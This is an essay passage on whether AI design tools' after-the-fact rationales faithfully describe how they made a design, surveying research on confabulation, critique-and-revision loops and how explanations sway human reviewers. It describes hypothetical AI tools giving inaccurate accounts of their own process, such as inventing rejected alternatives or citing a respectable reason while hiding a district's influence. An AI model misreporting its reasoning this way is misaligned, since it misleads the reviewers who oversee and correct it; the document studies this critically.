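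Llano and colleagues accept that explanations in creative work don't have to be faithful, but they worry about losing people's trust. They add that the system shouldn't take credit for its partner's ideas when it presents an advert to a client. This is a substantial exception, because assigning credit correctly requires knowing who contributed what.

One of Llano and colleagues' own examples shows how easily framing can displace useful information. A saxophonist who had performed with an improvising program found that its responses sometimes made no sense. The program's designer explained that a reset function occasionally cleared the musician's patterns from its memory. Yet Llano and colleagues imagine the program answering a listener's question about the performance with "I was enjoying what my partner was playing here." A listener might like that answer, but it leaves out the reset function,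 which the saxophonist could take into account at the next concert.

### Explaining the thing instead of its maker

In *Explaining Creative Artifacts*, Varshney, Rajani and Socher (2020) set out to explain creative works without examining the system that made them. They start from the idea that people create largely by association, so a reader will understand a new combination more easily if a chain of familiar associations connects its parts.

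Their method builds such a chain from a *knowledge graph*, a network in which the points are concepts and the links are associations between them:

1. List the components of the artefact and find them in the graph.
2. Give each link a length, with shorter links for stronger associations. If some components aren't connected, borrow a route through other concepts in the graph.
3. Find the shortest path that visits every component once.
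4. Present each step of the path as a reason why two components belong together.

If w(a, b) is the length of the link between components a and b, the method looks for the order a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that minimises

L = w(a₁, a₂) + w(a₂, a₃) + … + w(aₙ₋₁, aₙ)

This is a version of the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest trip through a list of towns. It becomes very hard for long lists, but Varshney and colleagues expect most artefacts to have no more than 10 or 15 components.

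Suppose the clinic's page has three components: blue, clinic and calendar. If blue is 2 units from clinic, clinic is 1 from calendar, and blue is 5 from calendar, the shortest path goes from blue to clinic to calendar, with a length of 3. The explanation might be that blue suits a clinic and a clinic needs a calendar.

Varshney and colleagues give the example of a new spice mixture for pastries, made of thyme, clove, tangerine peel oil, French lavender and lavender flower. Their graph links ingredients that share flavour compounds, with stronger links between those that share more. One step connects lavender flower to clove because both contain methyl benzoate, carvone and linalyl acetate. They show the two best paths through the five ingredients because people may find more than one explanation helpful.

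They call the system's inner workings "irrelevant to the present purpose", which is to reconstruct a human-like process that *could* have led to the mixture. The path depends only on the ingredients and the graph, so a program that had picked the five ingredients at random would get the same explanation as one that had searched for shared compounds. The path therefore adds no information about the process for a critic who already has the brief and the artefact.

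A cook can still learn something true about lavender and clove, and a chemist could check it. But Varshney and colleagues write that the two ingredients "are used together since they share" certain compounds, and this wording sounds like somebody's reason for combining them. They mention that users already treat creative software as if it were human, and an explanation modelled on human thought could strengthen that habit. The cook would learn just as much from "Lavender flower and clove share three flavour compounds", which doesn't suggest how the recipe came about.

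They hadn't yet tested the explanations on people. They also suggest that path lengths across many of a system's artefacts might measure its trustworthiness, which is more than the method can show. A long path shows that a combination is unusual, but a system can produce ordinary combinations through an untrustworthy process.

### Documents that tidy up the history

In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), Parnas and Clements argue that nobody designs software by deriving it step by step from a statement of requirements. Clients don't know exactly what they want, designers discover facts that force them to backtrack, and people bring in favourite ideas or reuse old code to save money. Parnas and Clements nevertheless advise designers to write the documents that an orderly process would have produced, a practice they call faking. If the design changes later, they advise rewriting the documents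 as if the change had been there from the start.

"A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It" (Parnas and Clements, 1986) compares software documentation to published mathematical proofs. The first proof of a theorem is often long and convoluted, and mathematicians publish a simpler one because readers care about whether the theorem is true, not how someone discovered it. The paper argues that people who maintain software likewise want to understand the program without retracing how it was developed.

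This is a strong argument for tidy rationales, but only where readers can check the claims themselves. A reader can check a published proof line by line, so it doesn't matter how the proof was found. Some claims in a design rationale can also be checked, such as a claim about the contrast between grey text and a white background. Others can't, such as "I chose blue because it calms patients", because nothing on the page can confirm that this was the reason.

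Although the orderly sequence is fake, Parnas and Clements also keep the part of the history that a maintainer is most likely to need. This record is meant to be accurate, and it covers every alternative the designers considered and rejected, with the reasons for considering and rejecting it, so that people who later wonder "why we did what we did" can find out.

An AI tool can easily imitate an orderly sequence of design steps after the fact, but it can't reconstruct a list of rejected alternatives if it never considered any. Suppose it writes that it rejected a green header for a clinic because green looked too much like the logo. If it never considered green, the clinic's next designer will wrongly believe that someone has already examined that option.

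In the process Parnas and Clements describe, designers don't count a decision as made until they have written it down, so the documents also govern the program. The documents are therefore more like an editable specification than a paragraph added to a finished page. As evidence that the approach works, Parnas and Clements cite a requirements document that testers and programmers were still using years after the software went into service. This is a single case, and the document may have stayed useful more because it was carefully written than because it followed the idealised order.

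### Whether people do any better

Someone could also defend AI rationales by pointing out that people make up reasons too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a classic study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

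In another study, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pairs raised the rate of expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

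Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most of them soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third later mentioned his hint. Some people also saw him twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem, but all of them credited the twirled weight and denied that the swinging cord had played a role.

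Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices using general beliefs about what usually causes what. These explanations are therefore right when the real cause is obvious and plausible. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 could have a similar origin, since that account described how people usually add. But Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often people are wrong in general.

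*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection, that sceptics confuse a decision with its causes. A shopper may accurately report that she compared the stockings' texture without knowing that their position influenced the comparison. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but the shopper's explanation still leaves out something that influenced her choice, so it isn't faithful in the sense that matters for design tools.

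#### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

In *choice-blindness* experiments, people explain a choice they never made. In the first, experimenters asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to point out the swap at the time in 87% of these trials. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons for real and swapped choices did not differ significantly on measures such as certainty and specificity.

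Later experiments suggest that people are less blind than this. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) secretly changed some of the ratings that 88 people had given to faces. The participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. But when told about the manipulation and asked for their original ratings, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of the trials.

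Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured people's pupils while swapping pictures on a screen. The pupils widened more for swapped pictures, whether or not people mentioned the swap, and some people later identified swaps they hadn't reported. The researchers call this "conclusive evidence" that people notice swaps without reporting them, which is probably too strong, because pupils can respond to things a person hasn't consciously noticed. If they are right, though, some participants were giving reasons for a choice they knew wasn't theirs. Those participants would have understood their own minds better than the first experiment suggested, but the reasons they stated would be no more faithful.

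#### When people know their reasons

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people can accurately report what drove their choices. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality, and then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with the importance of each feature as inferred from the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Many people had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without them.

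Observers who saw all the choices and were paid for accuracy did worse than the choosers at identifying what had mattered. This suggests that the choosers knew something they couldn't have learned just by watching their own behaviour. The choosers were much less accurate about whether they had used mental shortcuts.

These results are compatible with the stockings study. Morris and colleagues asked about features that people were deliberately comparing, while Nisbett and Wilson tested influences that hardly anyone would think of. A human designer choosing a blue for a header may know that contrast mattered more than fashion, but not that the blue they picked had an advantage because it was the last one on the screen.

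Designers also leave many of their reasons unstated. In *ClearFairy*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 12 professional interface designers to think aloud while they built web pages. The designers gave sufficient reasons for only 13.9% of their decisions, but this rose to 83.2% when an AI assistant asked them questions and suggested reasons they might have had. The assistant's own software classified reasons as sufficient or not, and in a separate check its classifications matched those of human judges about 80% of the time.

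The designers rejected 15% of the suggested reasons and revised another 24%, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. But accepting a suggestion shows only that the designer endorses the reason, not that it was behind the original decision. The choice-blindness experiments give reason to doubt that people can always distinguish a reason they endorse from one they acted on.

#### Whether this excuses the machine

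Human confabulation is a good reason not to hold AI tools to a standard no designer could meet, but it doesn't make their explanations any more informative. A manager who wants to know whether the tool will give the next clinic a blue header isn't helped by learning that a human designer might also have been wrong.

A model can also go wrong in at least one way that has no close human parallel. A person asked to think of a number from one to ten normally has the number in mind before saying it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Every run reached that point with the same text and therefore the same internal state, yet the model's later answers were spread across all ten options, so it hadn't settled on one. When the researchers wrote a secret choice into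 its context, the model gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability. A design tool that tells a manager what it "had in mind" may therefore be describing an intention that didn't exist until it wrote the sentence.

A tool's explanation is also easier to test than a person's. The clinic can remove "anxious patients" from the brief and generate 100 new pages, but a designer asked to redo the page would remember the original brief. People have to accept some uncertainty about each other's reasons because they often can't run this kind of experiment, whereas developers of design tools usually can.

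### Judging explanations by whether they help people act

*From Plausible to Actionable* proposes that researchers should also judge self-explanations by their *actionability*, or how well they help people make informed decisions and act effectively. According to its abstract, explanations can be "questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable". In one of its examples, a model sets out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the decision to a doctor. Different models could also argue for different options, giving a group more to consider.

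The body of the paper is more cautious, stating that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon" and that actionability can't replace faithfulness. This seems to contradict the abstract, but each statement is right about a different kind of action. A doctor who checks the evidence for a diagnosis can act on it safely, regardless of how the model came to mention it. A developer who changes a model because of its explanation needs that explanation to be faithful. The paper includes debugging and auditing among the possible uses of self-explanations, and both require faithful explanations.

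The paper reports no experiments but suggests comparing people's decisions with and without explanations. Such experiments would be worthwhile, but they couldn't show that an explanation was faithful, because Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which produces meaningless highlights, would do well in them.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose a related approach called "Explanatory AI". Its explanations answer the question "Why does this make sense?" rather than how the model arrived at an output. A nurse who receives a recommendation to change a dose may get little from a list that gives age a score of +0.12, and would rather know the medical reason for the change. Meske and colleagues based their design principles on existing theory and on research with six nursing staff and six AI experts. They present the approach as an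 addition to methods that examine the model, and insist that explanations remain truthful.

One of their examples shows why that condition matters. A loan officer might give a regulator a technical report on what influenced a decision, and give the applicant a narrative explanation. But a rejected applicant usually wants to know what to change before applying again. A narrative that makes sense and contains only true facts could still attribute the rejection to a short employment history when the model's decision was based on the applicant's debts, and the applicant may then wait a year for nothing.

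### Which uses survive

Whether an unfaithful rationale is good enough depends on what the reader does with it. The table applies this to the clinic's page.

| Use of the rationale | What has to be true | Must it give the real cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a student about colour | Blue does tend to calm people | No |
| Justifying the page to the clinic's director | The page suits the clinic's patients | No |
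| Starting a discussion about the header | The argument is clear enough to dispute | No |
| Predicting the tool's next header | The stated reason goes along with the tool's choices | Not always, but it helps |
| Correcting the tool's habits | The stated reason affects what the tool does | Yes |
| Checking that the tool followed the brand guide | The guide influenced the page | Yes |
| Giving credit or blame | The named person or system made the contribution | Yes |

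A reconstructed rationale can teach a student which colours suit a clinic, but not how designers work. Several of the designers in Son and colleagues' study thought that novices would learn from seeing an expert's trial and error, which a reconstruction leaves out or invents. If the director approves the page because the tool seems to have thought carefully about patients, the director is relying on a claim about the process as well as on the merits of blue. Whether unfaithful reasons mislead people who revise a design or review the system that made it also depends on whether those people treat the reasons as an account of the process.

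A developer could avoid deceiving anyone by labelling the text: "We wrote this explanation after the design, and it may not describe how the tool made it." It would be better still to reword the explanation so that it makes no claim about the tool's reasons. For example, "I chose blue because it calms anxious patients" could become "Blue may help anxious patients feel calm", which makes the same case for the header.

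With either change, the manager still wouldn't know why the header is blue. In the earlier example, where the blue usually came from a stock template, a label could stop the manager from believing the rationale "for calm". But the label is the same for every run, so the manager can't use it to identify the runs where the blue didn't come from the template.

A standard label could hide useful information. If one tool copies its rationale from a plan it wrote before making the page, and another has a separate model guess, the same warning on both makes them look equally uninformative. A more helpful label would state what the rationale was based on, such as "a separate model wrote this from the brief and a screenshot". The manager would then know whether to ask for the plan, or to delete "calm" from the brief and run the tool again.

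## Using rationales and critiques to revise a design

A clinic manager who dislikes the blue header on a booking page can get it changed by describing accurately what is wrong with it, without knowing why the tool used blue. But to get the tool to stop making blue headers, the manager usually needs some knowledge of where the blue comes from.

### The revision loop

Many systems revise designs in a loop, and a person can follow the same steps by hand:

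1. *Render.* A browser turns the code into a page that someone can look at or use. A screenshot is enough to show pale text, but not a form that rejects an entry without explanation.
2. *Critique.* A person or model examines the page and reports, for example, that the menu's pale grey letters are hard to read against the blue.
3. *Instruct.* Someone turns the critique into a change, such as "make the menu letters white".
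4. *Regenerate.* The tool edits the code or writes the page again, and may alter things nobody complained about.
5. *Compare.* A person or model looks at the old and new pages, keeps the better one, and stops or starts another round.

A false claim about the page does harm from the second step onwards, because the tool will probably act on it. In *DesignLab*, Yun, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a loop for presentation slides from two small language models, a reviewer that marks elements needing work and a contributor that changes them. They tested the reviewer on slides they had damaged on purpose. Depending on the type of damage, 13% to 26% of the elements it marked were undamaged. The contributor changed 96% to 100% of marked elements, so it offered almost no protection against the reviewer's mistakes. The comparison in the fifth step can catch a bad change, unless the judge makes the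 same mistake as the critic.

When someone is revising a design, a false claim about how it was made is often harmless. A critic might write that the menu letters are pale because the tool applied its stock theme. Even if that explanation is wrong, "make the menu letters white" is still the right instruction.

A tool's rationale can do harm if the critic reads it before judging the page, since after-the-fact justifications made most of the AI judges that Cai and colleagues tested more lenient. It can also keep a fault from being fixed. A designer who believes that a poster is grey out of deliberate restraint may leave it grey, when the colour came from a random seed. The rationale can also spoil the revision if the designer's instruction addresses the supposed cause instead of the page.

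### Repairing this page and changing the next one

Suppose the clinic has changed its brand colour to green. The manager writes "make the header green" and the tool replaces one colour code. This works whether the header was blue because of a template, the old logo or an attempt to make the page calming.

The manager then orders a page for a second branch and wants it to be green from the start. The tool explained last time that blue calms anxious patients, so the manager removes "calm" and "anxious" from the brief. If the blue is a template default, the new page will still be blue, even if the manager tries "energetic" and then "bold". In the earlier example, where the template accounted for 80% of the blue headers, deleting "calm" would turn only 20% of them green.

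Someone who knows about the default can change the template once, and every later page will use the new version. The tool's explanation didn't reveal the default, but a user could discover it by editing the brief and generating more pages.

As a shortcut, the manager can put "use a green header" in every brief, or fix the colour in an editable specification, and override the default without learning that it exists. That may be all the clinic needs for a single colour, but such a rule covers only the faults that somebody has noticed and put into words. If the same template also makes the buttons too small for elderly patients, the header rule won't help, whereas someone who opened the template to change the blue might well see the button size next to it.

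### How automated critiques compare with designers'

A critique has to be right about a page to help repair it. Models were poor at this in 2024, when designers in the UICrit project accepted only about 13% of the comments that Gemini Pro Vision made about mobile app screens.

Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptUI*, used the UICrit screens to compare later methods with designers' critiques:

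| Source of the critiques | Quality | Number of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Human designers | 0.75 | 17 |
| PerceptUI | 0.54 | 16 |
| The UICrit project's method, which shows a model example critiques | 0.48 | 14 |
| GPT-5 without examples | 0.37 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without examples | 0.35 | 24 |
| Gemini without examples | 0.31 | 29 |

The models without examples made the most comments, and their comments were rated the worst. Bougie and colleagues don't say who rated the critiques. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both have successors, so the gap may be smaller now.

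PerceptUI is a small model trained partly on reasons reconstructed by a larger model, GPT-5.5, which was given people's answers to questions about interfaces and wrote explanations of why each answer suited the person who gave it. Bougie and colleagues warn that such explanations "should not be treated as the true causal reasons" behind anyone's response. Yet a version of PerceptUI trained without them scored only 0.27 for its critiques, so invented reasons can evidently teach a model something about what to look for in a design.

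Presentation slides give a more detailed picture of the errors. For Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SlideAudit*, trained crowdworkers checked 2,400 slides for 19 kinds of flaw, such as hidden content or text that was too small. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the flaws in 200 of the slides. They scored each model with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the flaws and reports few that aren't there:

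F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the model reports. GPT-4o scored 0.476 when asked only to find problems and 0.655 when also given definitions of the flaws and a list of the objects on the slide. Part of the shortfall reflects differences in taste, because the crowdworkers' agreement with one another was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

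Zhang and colleagues also tested whether errors in the critiques carried over into plans for repairing the slides. GPT-4o critiqued 50 slides twice, once with the definitions and once without, and wrote a repair plan from each critique. Three design students judged every step of the plans. Without the definitions, 34.6% of the steps addressed a flaw that wasn't there, and 45.3% proposed an unnecessary fix. With them, the figures were 9.6% and 16.9%. For 41 of the slides, the students thought at least one of the two plans would significantly improve the design, and for 36 of these they preferred the plan from the critique written with the definitions. This shows that a better critique gives better instructions, but nobody carried out the plans to test the finished slides.

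A critic also has to identify the right part of the design. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, An, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered professional designs by moving elements or changing fonts and colours, and had people decide which versions were flawed. GPT-5, the best model they tested, judged whether a design had a given kind of flaw with 72.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. The boxes it drew around flaws overlapped the correct ones by just under 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a critic correctly reports crowding but marks the wrong corner of a poster, the tool may rearrange a part that was fine.

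Models that reason at length before answering did no better in this test. OpenAI's o3 reached 71.1% and o1 reached 67.1%. Training on the specific task helped much more with locating flaws. An and colleagues trained a small open model on explanations that tied each kind of flaw to a region of the design. Its overlap rose from 0.05 to 0.22, slightly above GPT-5's.

The evidence about newer models mainly concerns the comparison at the end of the loop. In *FigmaEval*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had agents create app and website designs in the design program Figma, where the agents could take screenshots as they worked. Three models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored the designs against 22 criteria. When professional designers chose between two designs for the same brief, without knowing which models had made them, the models' scores favoured the same design 76.6% of the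 time. A judge this accurate would often keep the better version, but choosing between two pages is easier than explaining what is wrong with a page.

### Whether critiques lead to better designs

UXBench tests critiques by their results, using a coding agent to repair web pages based on reports from eight models acting as critics. Wang and colleagues used 41 pages, 11 modelled on real products and 30 variations with different content and styling. A model normally could not finish its critique until it had tried enough of a page's controls. The coding agent, Claude Code, had instructions to preserve each page's brand and purpose. GPT-5.4-Mini, one of the eight critics, also rated the pages from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

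Across all the critics, the repairs raised the average rating by 0.176 (95% confidence interval 0.140 to 0.212). The pages improved most in how clearly they responded to users' actions, by 0.24 to 0.44 depending on the critic, which is consistent with critics having to press the buttons. They improved least in how efficiently users could complete multi-step tasks, by 0.03 to 0.12. A text edit can add a missing confirmation message more easily than it can reorganise a booking process.

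Six people with design experience also rated the pages, without knowing which model had written each report. They found gains of between 0.173 and 0.346, so the improvement doesn't appear only in the AI judge's ratings. But people and the judge ranked the critics differently. Reports by the model Kimi K2.5 came second in the automated ranking and sixth in the human one.

Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, tested the full cycle of critique and revision on 600 requests from WebDev Arena, a site where people compare websites made by AI. After a model generated a page, Claude Sonnet 4.5 critiqued a screenshot of it. A second critic used this critique and the code to write advice for a model that revised the page. An AI judge rated each version from 1 to 10, averaging scores for the code and the appearance.

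| Version of the page | Distill-Qwen-14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 5.24 | 7.44 | 7.58 |
| Revised once without a critique | 5.32 | not tested | not tested |
| After one round of critique | 5.56 | 7.71 | 7.96 |
| After three rounds | 5.69 | 7.86 | 8.05 |
| Best of the four versions | 6.17 | 8.16 | 8.40 |

The scores rose in every round for all three models, including Sonnet, which critiqued its own work. But the improvement of up to 17.8% reported in the abstract comes from the bottom row, where the same judge selected the best version and supplied its score. A page that scored high by luck was therefore more likely to be chosen. After three rounds without this selection, the improvement was 8.7%.

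Sansford and colleagues also report that Sonnet's best version came after at least one round of critique for 86% of the requests. If all four versions were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, one of the three later versions would still score highest 75% of the time.

Over three rounds, the loop raised the weakest model's pages from 5.62 to 6.56 on fulfilling the request visually, but also lowered their code quality from 4.92 to 4.76. The researchers had told the code critic to put visual problems first. The clinic might get a clearer page whose code is slightly harder to maintain, and the manager would have no way to see the change in the code.

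People can also use automated critiques. Chen and colleagues ran two controlled studies, with 48 participants in total, of CritiqueCrew, a system that presents critiques from the viewpoints of a designer, a product manager and an engineer. In the first, CritiqueCrew led to broader coverage of problems and better solutions than a conventional checker. It also lets designers preview and apply fixes, so the critiques may not account for all of the difference. The second study is more informative about the critiques themselves because it compared the three viewpoints with a single AI expert. The three viewpoints again led to better designs.

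### Separating the critique from the extra attempt

A page may improve after a critique simply because the model had another go at it. The critique may also help by reminding the model of things that matter on any page, such as contrast and spacing. To find out how much its specific observations contribute, researchers need to compare several revisions of the same page:

s_C − s_0 = (s_R − s_0) + (s_G − s_R) + (s_C − s_G)

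Here s_0 is the score of the original page, s_R the score after a revision with no critique, s_G the score after one with generic advice, and s_C the score after one with the real critique. The three brackets are the gains from trying again, from generic advice, and from the critique's comments on this particular page.

For Distill-Qwen-14B, one round of critique raised the score by 0.32 points. Revising without a critique raised it by 0.08, so about a quarter of the gain needed no critique. The remaining 0.24 covers the second and third brackets together. Some of it could come from general design knowledge passed on by Sonnet, a much stronger model than the one that made the page. The revision without a critique also used about half as many tokens, so the two methods didn't get equal computation.

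In UXBench, Wang and colleagues compared the repaired pages with the originals but never asked Claude Code to improve a page without a report, so how much of the 0.176 improvement came from the reports is unknown. A capable coding agent might achieve much of it by itself.

Comparing critics helps partly separate the effect of the reports from the effect of an extra attempt. The same agent made one repair from each report, so the extra attempt can't explain why some reports led to larger gains. In the automated ratings, the best and worst critics were only 0.08 apart, which could easily be chance. In the human ratings, repairs based on GPT-5.4's reports gained 0.346 and those based on Qwen-3.6-Plus's gained 0.173. The confidence intervals barely overlap, so the reports themselves probably made a difference, although a report could also do better by prompting more changes rather than by describing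 the page more accurately.

| Study | Revision without a critique | Generic or mismatched critique | Comparison between critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | Eight models' reports |
| Sansford and colleagues | Yes, for the weakest of three models | No | No |
| Yun and colleagues | Yes, but with a single attempt | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Two critiques by one model, with plans that nobody carried out |

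A mismatched critique is a real critique of a different page. It serves as a placebo, with the length and tone of a critique but no information about the page being revised. UReason made a similar swap by giving Bagel its own reasoning about an unrelated picture.

For design critiques, though, substituting a mismatched critique can make the design worse. If it mentions a problem with a calendar that the page doesn't have, the tool may add one. A real critique would then look valuable partly because the substitute did damage. Generic advice such as "check the contrast, spacing and error messages" avoids this problem, but it may be shorter and sound less authoritative. It would be best to test both substitutes.

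Researchers should also compare the critique loop with generating more pages from the original brief. In the study of web code, three rounds of critique raised the scores by 0.43 to 0.46 points, depending on the model, and choosing the best of the four versions added another 0.30 to 0.48. Generating four independent first drafts and having the same judge choose the best might have produced much of that total gain. To test this, researchers should give both methods the same token budget and have a second judge, preferably a person, score the version the first judge chose from each.

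### What a loop can do without a diagnosis

Despite these gaps, there is a good case for revising designs with critics that have no information about how the designs were made. In DesignLab, the reviewer only marks the elements that should change, without giving reasons. Yun and colleagues tried the system on 77 rough slides they had made by hand, so there was no generating model to understand. When 32 people rated slides from before and after each revision, the ratings rose from round to round and then levelled off. The system marks every element in the first round, so the first improvement doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement, but the later rounds depend on its marks.

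A company can also keep using a critic of this kind after it replaces its image or coding model, whereas an explanation of the old model's habits would be out of date.

Training a model on repaired pages can improve its first attempts, even if no one has found what caused the original faults. Sansford and colleagues ran their loop on 1,200 further requests and trained Distill-Qwen-14B on each request and the best version of its page, without the critiques. On new requests, the model's first attempts scored 5.47, up from 5.24. That is about half the gain from three rounds of critique, and it took roughly the same number of tokens as an ordinary first attempt.

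Preventing a fault may not require knowing its cause. A company with a thousand corrected pages could retrain its model on them and might see fewer faults, including some it had never identified. But retraining changes only the model. If separate software inserts the blue template after the model has finished, the headers will stay blue no matter how many green pages the model learns from. The company would have to find out what makes the headers blue before it could tell whether retraining was worth the cost.

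Without either remedy, the loop has to repair the same fault repeatedly. One round of critique used almost six times as many tokens as generating the page once. DesignLab's reviewer also missed many faults, finding about 70% of altered colours and text styles but only 15% of shapes that the researchers had moved out of place.

Suppose the clinic's template makes the menu text too pale on every page, and a critic notices this four times out of five. If the clinic orders 100 pages, the loop will repair 80 and leave 20 that some patients can't read. Correcting the template would fix all 100. If the manager trusts a false explanation and rewrites the brief instead, all 100 pages will still start out with pale text, and the critic will still catch 80, so it makes sense to keep the loop running while someone looks for the cause.

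## Using rationales to oversee generative systems

Suppose the clinic is one of forty in a group, and a reviewer at head office has to decide whether to publish each page the design tool builds and whether the group should keep using the tool. Reading the tool's rationale takes a minute and testing a page properly may take an hour, so the reviewer has a reason to be tempted to rely on the rationale.

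### What a reviewer needs to know

A reviewer approving one page needs to know whether it works and suits the patients. Artefact consistency is enough for this, as long as the reviewer also looks for faults that the rationale doesn't mention. If the tool writes that patients can choose an appointment using only the keyboard, and they can, the reviewer doesn't need to know why the tool built the page that way.

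Predicting what the tool will do for the other 39 clinics is harder, because one page that matches its rationale is little evidence about the next. A rationale that names the wrong cause can still predict pages for similar briefs. But if the tool makes headers blue because the brief contains the word "patients", and its rationale cites the medical setting, the reviewer will wrongly expect a blue header for the group's medical supply warehouse if that brief doesn't mention patients. Prediction doesn't require a faithful rationale, but having one makes predictions about unfamiliar briefs safer.

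To find a hidden influence, the reviewer needs a faithful rationale or other evidence about the process. Suppose the tool puts a large notice about unpaid bills on pages for clinics in poorer districts, and explains that "clear payment information builds trust". The rationale matches the page and gives a respectable reason, but it leaves out the district's influence. The reviewer has the same problem if the tool copies another company's template and presents the layout as a response to the clinic's needs.

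Assigning responsibility requires a record of who did what. If patients can't book appointments with a keyboard, the brief may have omitted the requirement, the tool may have ignored it, a later script may have broken the page, or the reviewer may have approved the page without testing keyboard use. Even a perfectly faithful account of the tool's reasons would cover only part of that record. Meske and colleagues ask who is responsible when an understandable but imperfect explanation informs a high-stakes decision. That question would apply if the reviewer approved the page because of its rationale.

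### How explanations affect people's judgement

Several experiments have found that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's output, including when it is wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge answers by the model DeepSeek-R1 to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants, who each judged four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

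| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An explanation written afterwards, in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

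Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. People who saw no explanation were the worst at telling the answers apart, and those who saw the full reasoning did as well as those who saw both sides. The two-sided arguments stand out because people accepted fewer wrong answers, but each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% and the fall to 46.9% could both be due to chance.

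Whether a one-sided explanation helps also depends on how often the AI is right. If nine in ten answers were right, and the rates at which people accept right answers and wrong answers stayed the same, these explanations would raise the share of correct judgements from 59% to 71%. If only one in ten were right, the share would fall from 47% to 45%. An overseer may also consider it worse to accept a wrong output than to reject a right one.

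People rated 83.0% of the after-the-fact explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote those explanations and took no part in producing the answers.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested whether people notice bad reasoning. Each of 68 people read answers to six factual questions, with a rationale that was either sound or contained a planted error. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. People accepted the answer 94% of the time when the rationale was sound and 86% when it was flawed. They accepted it 96% of the time after an expression of confidence and 84% after an expression of doubt, so the closing sentence affected acceptance more than an error in the reasoning did. Showing the rationale immediately, after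 a delay, or when people clicked a button made no significant difference.

Participants who accepted an answer with a flawed rationale weren't necessarily wrong to do so. In the paper's example, the rationale places Miami in California, but the answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast, is correct. The experiment also had no condition without a rationale, so it can't show whether rationales increased acceptance.

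In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems from a law school admission test and help from an AI that got five of them right. People who saw only the AI's answers solved 6.18 problems on average, those who also saw a summary of its reasoning solved 6.11, and those who saw the full reasoning solved 5.46. Seeing either the summary or the full reasoning raised trust from 3.61 to at least 3.80 on a five-point scale. The full reasoning may not have caused the drop in performance, because that group also used a different model and had to press a button to see its answer. The answer-only and summary groups used the same model, and the summary increased trust without improving performance.

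Seeing an AI's reasoning can also lead people to give less weight to something they know and the AI doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), the researchers told participants that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information they had. Participants still agreed with the AI 81.3% of the time when they saw a brief version of its reasoning and 81.7% when they saw a long one, compared with 77.3% when they saw none. The reviewer at head office who knows that one clinic's patients are mostly over 80 may likewise give that fact less weight after reading a fluent paragraph about modern typography.

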